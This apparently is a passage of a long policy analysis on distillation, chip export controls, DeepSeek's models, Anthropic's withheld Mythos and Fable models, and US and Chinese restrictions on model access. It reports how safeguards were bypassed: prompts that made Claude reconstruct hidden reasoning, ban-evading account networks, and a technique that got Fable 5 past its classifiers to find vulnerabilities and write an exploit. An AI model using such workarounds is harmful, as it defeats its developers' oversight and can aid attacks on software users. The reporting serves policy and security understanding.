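OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, which limits what DeepSeek could have taken. The answers alone would have helped little in training a model on mathematics, because competition problems already come with known solutions. A competitor could have used OpenAI's models to grade answers or write ordinary chatbot replies, but neither would have shown how o1 reasoned.

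To copy the reasoning, DeepSeek would have had to trick OpenAI's model into revealing it, which is probably what OpenAI meant by getting around guardrails. Even a small number of examples could have been useful, since DeepSeek's cold-start stage used only a few thousand and Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on 1,000.

However, the cold-start examples were not the source of R1's skill at mathematics. R1-Zero, which was trained without them, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the examples, the model scored only 59.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 74.0%. DeepSeek attributed the 59.0% score to the small number of examples. Copied reasoning might have made R1's output easier to read or saved DeepSeek some work, but it could explain most of R1's ability only if DeepSeek seriously misdescribed how it trained R1-Zero.

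### The accusations of February 2026

OpenAI renewed its allegations in a memo to the House committee on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and said it had detected new methods of evading its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI also said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

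Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect output from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, the grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
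| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, the use of software tools, and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Even if each of its exchanges had produced a usable training example, the total would have been less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. That many examples is enough to affect a model's behaviour, though some of the exchanges produced only a grade.

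Anthropic also said that DeepSeek's prompts worked around hidden reasoning by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind it. This plausible reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer. It may still be good enough for training, since s1 learned from examples of which only about half had correct answers.

Anthropic's accusations are more specific than OpenAI's. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and other technical records, and had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. But it did not release the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and did not claim that any of it went into R1. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating "corporate law", but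 the passage Fortune quoted mentions only Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

Anthropic's post suggests that blocking accounts would slow a determined competitor without stopping it. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers offer access through large networks of accounts, and a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has since built detection tools, tightened its checks on new accounts and begun sharing information with other laboratories. It is also developing ways to make Claude's output less useful for training.

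In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in a memo that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. If these products only appear to match the American ones, they are poorer substitutes than their scores suggest, and access to the originals keeps more of its bargaining value. But no single supplier can prevent distillation, because newcomers can also distill R1 and other open-weight models.

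### When the H800 was legal

The Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia could therefore keep selling fast chips by slowing their connections. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by the House committee, engineers made the first such chip by reducing the performance of Nvidia's top product, partly by physically burning parts of it. Nvidia was marketing the new chip two months later.

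The H800 followed in March 2023. It performed the arithmetic used in AI training as fast as the H100, but its links to other chips in the same server ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until October 2023, when the Commerce Department stopped exempting chips with slower connections.

The new rule stopped further exports but did not require Chinese companies to give up the H800s they already had. DeepSeek trained V3 about a year after legal sales ended. It has not said when it bought its chips, but Nvidia has said that DeepSeek acquired its H800s lawfully.

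Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It has only about 15% of the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic, but slightly faster memory. The slow arithmetic makes it poor for training. But memory speed often limits how fast a model generates text, so the H20 is good for serving customers, especially with models that write long chains of thought. The Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) noted that new chip restrictions arrived as the committee published its report. The US government agreed to let H20 sales resume that summer.

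### Estimates of DeepSeek's chips and spending

DeepSeek has not published an inventory of its chips. SemiAnalysis made the most widely cited estimate, 60,000 Nvidia chips, in January 2025, and the House committee repeated it.

| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | March to October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Early 2024 to April 2025 |
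| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

The A100s are well documented. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, built a computing cluster with 10,000 of them, which its engineers described in a technical paper. DeepSeek has disclosed that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. It also reported that its service for V3 and R1 used an average of 1,814 H800s, and at most 2,224, over one day at the end of February 2025. The rest of the estimate depends on SemiAnalysis's own sources.

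The committee wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted". Most of these chips were legal to export when they first went on sale, so the total does not imply smuggling on that scale. By SemiAnalysis's figures, only the 10,000 H100s could never have entered China legally without a licence. The press release said that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips", but that number covers all the chips the company may own, not just those it used to build its models.

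The evidence for smuggling is incomplete. The committee reported that Singapore had charged three people over the illegal export of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the Reuters story it cited described only a fraud case that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. The committee also pointed out that Nvidia attributes a large share of its revenue to Singapore but ships less than 2% there. That could indicate diversion to China, but Nvidia says international customers have their invoices sent to Singapore and their chips sent elsewhere. In June 2025, an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used H800s.

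SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. It believed High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips and also used them for trading, research and serving customers. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million covers a single training run, so DeepSeek and SemiAnalysis could both be right. Running 10,000 H800s for a year provides 87.6 million GPU hours, enough to train V3 about 31 times. If the estimate is even roughly correct, DeepSeek had ample computing power for the experiments that its published costs leave out.

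### What the chip controls did

The 2022 rule left the H800 with slow connections, and DeepSeek's software made up for much of that weakness. Some commentators concluded from V3 and R1 that the controls had failed because better engineering had compensated for worse hardware. They were partly right, but the H800 was still a powerful chip, and DeepSeek had more than two thousand of them for V3. Its success showed that limiting connection speed was not enough, but it did not show that a company could build such a model without advanced chips.

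Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended the controls in a January 2025 essay, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls quickly every year, and that V3 was roughly in line with this trend. He thought DeepSeek's chips were a mix of some that Washington had not yet banned, some shipped before a ban, and some that were probably smuggled. On this view, the controls had not yet had time to work, and would matter more once the best models required millions of chips, which would be much harder to smuggle.

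The delay could be long. V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An A100 can perform up to 3.12 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them running at 20% of that speed would need

3.3 × 10²⁴ / (10,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.2) ≈ 5.3 million seconds, or about 61 days.

This is optimistic, because High-Flyer's A100 cluster had slow connections of its own and the A100 does not support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Still, it suggests that a ban on the H800 from the start might have delayed V3 without preventing it, since High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, already owned a large cluster before the first controls took effect.

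Anthropic also used the distillation dispute to argue for controls, writing that people mistake the progress of Chinese laboratories for proof that controls don't work, when much of that progress comes from American models. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, similarly described distillation as a way around the controls. Anthropic added that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. That is doubtful for fine-tuning, because training a model of V3's size in three passes over R1's 4.3 billion tokens of examples takes about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, less than 0.1% of the computing needed to pre-train V3. The argument is stronger for building the base model and for reinforcement learning, in which the new model must generate many answers.

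DeepSeek's own statements support the view that a shortage of chips holds it back. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese publication 36Kr, Liang Wenfeng said that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and use of data were each about half as efficient. In February 2025, soon after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek temporarily stopped API customers from adding credit, citing a shortage of server capacity.

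That shortage is hard to explain if DeepSeek had 60,000 chips, because its service was using fewer than 2,300 H800s a few weeks later. DeepSeek may have reserved most of its chips for research, or it may have had far fewer than SemiAnalysis thought.

DeepSeek's shortage of servers did little to protect the value of o1, because Microsoft and other hosts could serve R1 to the customers that DeepSeek could not. To delay this substitute for o1, the export controls would have had to stop DeepSeek from training it.

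### Later models and Chinese chips

DeepSeek has since tried to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, with more success in running models than in training them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's release. According to the newspaper's sources, DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train a successor on them, and it went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's to run the model. The problems helped delay the successor's release.

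DeepSeek's public releases show the same shift. V3.1, released in August 2025, used an 8-bit number format that DeepSeek said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, supported an experimental version of V3.2 as soon as DeepSeek published it the following month. But DeepSeek still based its published estimates of V3.2's running costs on H800s. In December, it acknowledged that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it.

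That month, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation to develop its next model. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling. If the report is correct, DeepSeek still preferred banned American chips to legal Chinese ones for its most demanding work.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said that a shortage of high-end computing severely limited how many requests it could handle for V4-Pro, the larger version. It expected to cut the price substantially once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems became available in quantity later that year. More than three years after the first controls, the supply of chips still limited DeepSeek's own service, but foreign hosts with Nvidia chips could offer the same model without that limit.

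## Withholding in 2026: Anthropic's models and China's draft export controls

In April 2026, the month DeepSeek previewed V4, Anthropic announced a model that it would not sell to the public. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two newer models from every foreigner. In October, the Chinese government proposed requiring licenses to export its companies' best models. Those models had been the main source of free substitutes for American ones. If R1 had set a pattern, a free equivalent of any model Anthropic withheld should have appeared within months, probably from China.

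### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the April model Claude Mythos Preview. It is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking skill to its programming skill, since a model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find its flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Attackers could use such a model to find the same flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, wrote that the company's reason for the restriction was that the software industry needed time to prepare.

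Anthropic therefore offered Mythos Preview only to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing. The participants included eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The output price was about twice what OpenAI charged for o1 at launch. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the decision to restrict access unusual.

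This was stricter than OpenAI's withholding of o1, because Anthropic also kept the public from using the model. OpenAI had let the public pay to use o1.

Withholding was also meant to give defenders time to repair flaws, and a later free equivalent would not undo those repairs. If a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in April and its users install the update, a model published in December cannot exploit that flaw. A lead of a few months can be enough for such repairs, even if it is too short to protect a company's prices. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argued similarly for acting before such abilities might become available without the same safeguards.

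### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies for signs of hacking. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system blocks the answer and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still reach only harmless material.

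Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that, in early data, at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any such diversion. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic was selling most of a model's abilities to everyone while reserving one for selected customers. It could do this only because the model ran on computers it controlled. Anyone with a copy of the weights could have run the model without the classifiers, just as people who downloaded R1 could leave out the filter DeepSeek used on its own service.

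### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and Business Standard published its account as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick required Anthropic, until further notice, to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties for breaking the requirement.

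The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. That evening it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its older models were still available.

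The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had controlled the export of weights but not API access. Lutnick now treated use of Anthropic's model over the internet as an export, even though the company had not sent any weights abroad.

In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), lawyers at Mayer Brown considered this novel and legally doubtful. The Bureau of Industry and Security had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which implies that the Bureau did not already have it.

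Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for this fear, but they knew of no precedent for applying the second provision to all foreigners everywhere. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

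### The evidence behind the order

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why he thought the restriction was necessary, so most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

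Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these results are right, the technique gave foreigners only what they could already get from a Chinese supplier.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and its tests covered only this one technique. Lutnick may have been more worried about what someone would find next. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a "universal" jailbreak, one that worked in all cases, would have given any Fable customer something close to Mythos 5. Nobody had found one, but Anthropic thought people probably would eventually.

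The company wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but complained that this order had not followed one.

### How the order ended

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted a group of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

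Foreign customers did not gain access to Mythos 5 so quickly. A Reuters report of 8 July, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), said that only some trusted American organisations could use it. Anthropic and the government were still discussing access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended work that was already under way, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

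The US government had used its control over foreign access to get safety commitments, much as the bargaining proposals of 2023 and 2024 had suggested. But the commitments came from an American company already subject to American law, and no foreign government promised anything in return for access to Fable 5.

Officials soon applied a milder restriction to OpenAI. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that they asked the company to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

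### Whether GLM-5.2 replaced the withdrawn models

On Saturday 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, to subscribers of its programming service. It published the weights under the MIT License on 16 June, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). Z.ai advertised "no regional limits, technical access without borders" in the description that accompanies the download, *GLM-5.2-FP8* (Z.ai, 2026).

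Graylin and Rosenwasser called the release the market's reply to Washington and said the timing was no coincidence. They offered no evidence about Z.ai's motives, and they dated the open release to 13 June, three days too early. Z.ai must have built the model before Lutnick's letter arrived, but the letter came at 5:21 on Saturday morning in Beijing, which left the company most of a day to bring forward a launch. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, the weights and the official announcement came three days after the model itself, which would fit a hurried launch.

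Z.ai did not claim to have matched Fable 5. The strongest Anthropic model in its published comparison was Opus 4.8, and GLM-5.2 scored lower than it on eight of the nine programming results. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, GLM-5.2 scored 62.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. On NL2Repo, which tests writing a whole software project from a description, GLM-5.2 scored 48.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%.

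*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported two tests that included Fable 5. The table also lists the prices that Willison and Fortune reported.

| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase, writing business documents (Elo rating) | 1,266 | 1,356 | 1,587 |
| PostTrainBench, fine-tuning small language models (%) | 34.3 | 34.1 | 30.7 |
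| Price per million input tokens | $1.40 | $5 | $10 |
| Price per million output tokens | $4.40 | $25 | $50 |

By the usual Elo formula, a gap of 321 points means judges would prefer Fable 5's document to GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time. GLM-5.2 did better on PostTrainBench, but small differences on that test mean little. Z.ai's own score for Opus 4.8 was 37.2%, which would put Opus 4.8 ahead of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 ranked second to Fable 5 on a public leaderboard for web development.

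Government testers also placed GLM-5.2 below the best American models. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Washington was worried about hacking, and AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had made one of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured.

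In a joint test by the two institutes, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but was far behind the leading American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

GLM-5.2 was therefore an alternative to Fable 5 for ordinary programming and office work, but not to Mythos 5. Most customers who lost Fable 5 had better alternatives, because they could still use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. They might still choose GLM-5.2 because its output cost less than a tenth as much as Fable 5's and nobody could take it away from them. At one byte per weight, its 753 billion weights take up about 753 gigabytes, so a company could run it on one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips.

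Other companies used the second reason in their marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser noted that the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a model as free of "the risk of export controls", and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate. They argued that Washington had taught foreign governments and businesses not to depend on American AI. But they gave no figures for customers who left after 12 June, and the companies' marketing does not show that anyone bought their products.

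### Beijing considers limits of its own

Z.ai could make its offer only while the Chinese government let it publish its best weights, and in the weeks around the release, officials were discussing whether to restrict this. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to consider limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two of the people said the limits could apply to both open and closed models, though perhaps only future ones.

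Officials also discussed treating any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Two sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos to attack Chinese software. Neither the ministry nor the companies responded to Reuters.

The government had already acted to keep AI companies under Chinese control. In April, it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. In May, Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system for open-source AI, in which developers of basic tools would only have to notify the authorities, while the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China.

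### The draft of 16 October 2026

The proposal was milder than the strictest of those ideas. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. According to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), 23 of the additions are AI technologies, including language models, AI agents, chip designs and computing clusters.

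For a large language model above certain thresholds, a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, lists the source code, the architecture and the techniques for training the model and running it efficiently. By its reading, a model is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
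- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights;
- it ranks among the top ten in the world in public evaluations.

Bloomberg described the size test more narrowly, as covering models with at least 2 trillion parameters that were also trained on "important data". Chinese regulators use that term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A very large model trained only on ordinary web pages might therefore fall outside the test.

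The Commerce Department had also used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the AI Diffusion Rule, but no Chinese company had reached it. ChinaTalk cited Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers are short of computing power and favour mixture-of-experts models, so a limit on model size affects them sooner than a limit on training operations.

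The ranking test gives officials the most discretion. It covers measures including overall performance, skill in a specialised field, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. The ministries did not say whose rankings count. Under ChinaTalk's reading, a top-ten place on any one measure could be enough to meet the test.

The ministries also proposed several exceptions. Technology that is already public would need no licence, so Beijing would not try to recall R1 or GLM-5.2. The ministries promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for new open-source releases. Chinese companies could continue to serve foreign customers through apps, websites and other online services without a licence.

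Installing a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company might get an automatic licence to do so on its own equipment. Foreign cloud companies would be more exposed to the controls. DeepSeek lacked the servers to meet demand for R1, and Microsoft and other hosts supplied the rest. If Beijing let a company sell API access but refused a licence to export the weights, foreign users would have to share whatever computing power the company could spare.

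The ministries allowed a month for public comment on the draft, but from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register certain exports of the listed technologies, including transactions already under way. Registration covers selling or licensing technology to foreigners and transferring its owner to foreign control, as in the Manus deal. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thought might refer to publishing a model openly. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which the ministry had imposed a registration requirement alongside a draft.

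### Would the draft have stopped V3 and R1?

DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and turning V3-Base into R1 added comparatively little. Both models have 671 billion weights.

| Test in the draft | Threshold | V3 and R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10²⁶ operations | About a thirtieth of the threshold |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | About a third of the threshold |
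| World ranking | Top ten | R1 shared first place in Chatbot Arena; V3 came second on the Aider programming leaderboard |

Only the ranking test could have covered DeepSeek's models, and it would probably have applied too late. R1 reached the top of Chatbot Arena on 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek published the weights. By then, the exception for public technology would have applied. The test works better on a model that a company sells through an API before releasing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 for three days. To stop the release of a model like R1, officials would have to estimate its ranking beforehand or require developers to submit it for testing before release.

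Even if they had done so, DeepSeek might have received an automatic licence for an open-source release. But it would have had to apply, which would have given the government a chance to refuse. A licence requirement might also have covered DeepSeek's papers, since the draft includes architecture and training techniques. Without the papers, people could still have run and distilled R1, but other developers would have found it harder to learn how to train a successor.

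### What Beijing may want

The Ministry of Commerce gave security as its reason. A spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious entities might misuse advanced AI to attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and said the controls were not aimed at any particular country. This reason is consistent with the worries officials expressed about Mythos in the summer. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model with similar abilities, attackers could use the model against Chinese software too, and the government could not recall it.

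Others see the draft as a source of leverage. ChinaTalk noted that most of the recent additions to the catalogue concern rare earths, magnets and battery materials, which other countries find hard to buy elsewhere. In 2020, Beijing added algorithms to the list after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that Beijing was signalling that it would not stand still in industries where its advantage is growing, even as relations with the West became steadier. On this view, Beijing could bargain with licences for Chinese models, as the American advocates of leverage had hoped to bargain with access to American ones.

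The exceptions make it less likely that Beijing intends to cut foreigners off soon. Chinese companies have won users abroad largely by giving models away, and a government that wanted to end this would be unlikely to offer automatic licences for open-source releases. But Beijing could stop granting those licences at any time, and the ranking test is vague enough to cover almost any successful model. ChinaTalk thought that Beijing was using the registration requirement to gather information before deciding what to restrict. The draft suggests that the government has not decided what to do about open models but wants the legal power to act if it does.

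The draft also gives developers a reason to publish soon, because anything they publish before the rules take effect is exempt. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meituan and Xiaomi all have models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expected their next ones to pass 2 trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

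## How long the lead lasted

DeepSeek published R1's weights 130 days after OpenAI began selling o1-preview and 46 days after OpenAI released the full o1. OpenAI's lead therefore lasted about four months if R1 was only as good as o1-preview, and about six weeks if it was as good as o1.

### Counting back from the open model

The usual method, which yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes as a formula, starts from the open model's score:

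lag = D − T

D is the day the developer published the weights. T is the first day the public could use a closed model that had scored at least as high.

| Open model | Closed model | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (20 January 2025) | o1 (5 December 2024) | 46 |
| R1 | o1-preview (12 September 2024) | 130 |
| R1 | GPT-4o (13 May 2024) | 252 |
| V3 (26 December 2024) | o1-preview | 105 |
| V3 | GPT-4o | 227 |

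How long R1 lagged behind OpenAI's models depends on the test. On AIME and Codeforces, R1 scored far above o1-preview and about level with o1, a lag of 46 days. On GPQA Diamond, it scored slightly below o1-preview, a lag of 130 days. On SimpleQA, it answered fewer questions correctly than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the lag was at least 252 days.

Analysts avoid choosing a test by combining many of them into one index, but tiny differences in score can then change the measured lag by months. On the October 2025 edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI gave o1-mini 136.75 points, the best score of any model released in September 2024, and gave o1 140.56. An open model published on 20 January 2025 would have been 130 days behind with 136.7 points but only 46 days behind with 136.8, although it would still have been nearly four points short of o1. This happens because closed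 models improve in jumps, and an open model that passes one step is treated as if it had already reached the next.

On the same index, V3 scored 132.3 points, well above the 128.4 of the May 2024 GPT-4o. The first closed models to reach V3's score were o1-preview and o1-mini, so its lag was 105 days, rather than the 227 days since GPT-4o's release.

### R1 among other open models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to models released between May 2024 and December 2026, using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The Progress Index puts models from different years on a common scale, whereas the company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions.

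| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release | First public closed model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview or o1-mini |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

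Raschka named the closed model only for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. The other three closed models were inferred by counting back the number of days he gave, starting from the planned publication date in the case of Kimi K3. R1 took longer to catch up than every other model in the table except Ergo.

Llama 3.1 405B had matched GPT-4o five months before V3 came out. It scored less than half a point below GPT-4o on Epoch's index, a difference too small to mean much.

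The best open-weight model's lag grows until someone publishes a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December because it was still the best open-weight model.

Someone deciding whether to withhold a model needs to count in the other direction, from a closed model to the first open one that matches it. Raschka's scores make this possible for Fable 5, the subject of Washington's June 2026 order. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher, so an open-weight model had overtaken Fable 5 on general ability within 148 days of Fable 5's release. That is close to the 130 days from o1-preview to R1.

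In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag across the models on its index at three months. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, which its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described as a slight widening. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, arrived at a similar estimate of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called Mozilla's report partly advocacy.

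These averages hide a lot of uncertainty about individual models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score 153 days earlier. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6.

### What the government institutes found

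The US government's CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It compared R1, R1's May 2025 update and V3.1 with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. Its advantage was greatest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI did not convert the gap into months. The results don't measure how far behind R1 was at its release, because R1 was eight months old by then and GPT-5 was less than two months old.

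In a table published that December, CAISI gave R1 72.6% on GPQA, about what DeepSeek had reported. On the software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 25.4%, about half the 49.2% that DeepSeek had reported. Some of that difference may come from the set-up. CAISI has said that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different instructions, supporting software and token limits. R1 also solved only 16.7% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 49.5% for gpt-oss. CAISI did not test o1 alongside R1, so these results can't be used to calculate how long R1 lagged behind o1. They do suggest that R1 matched o1 more reliably on exam questions than on long practical tasks.

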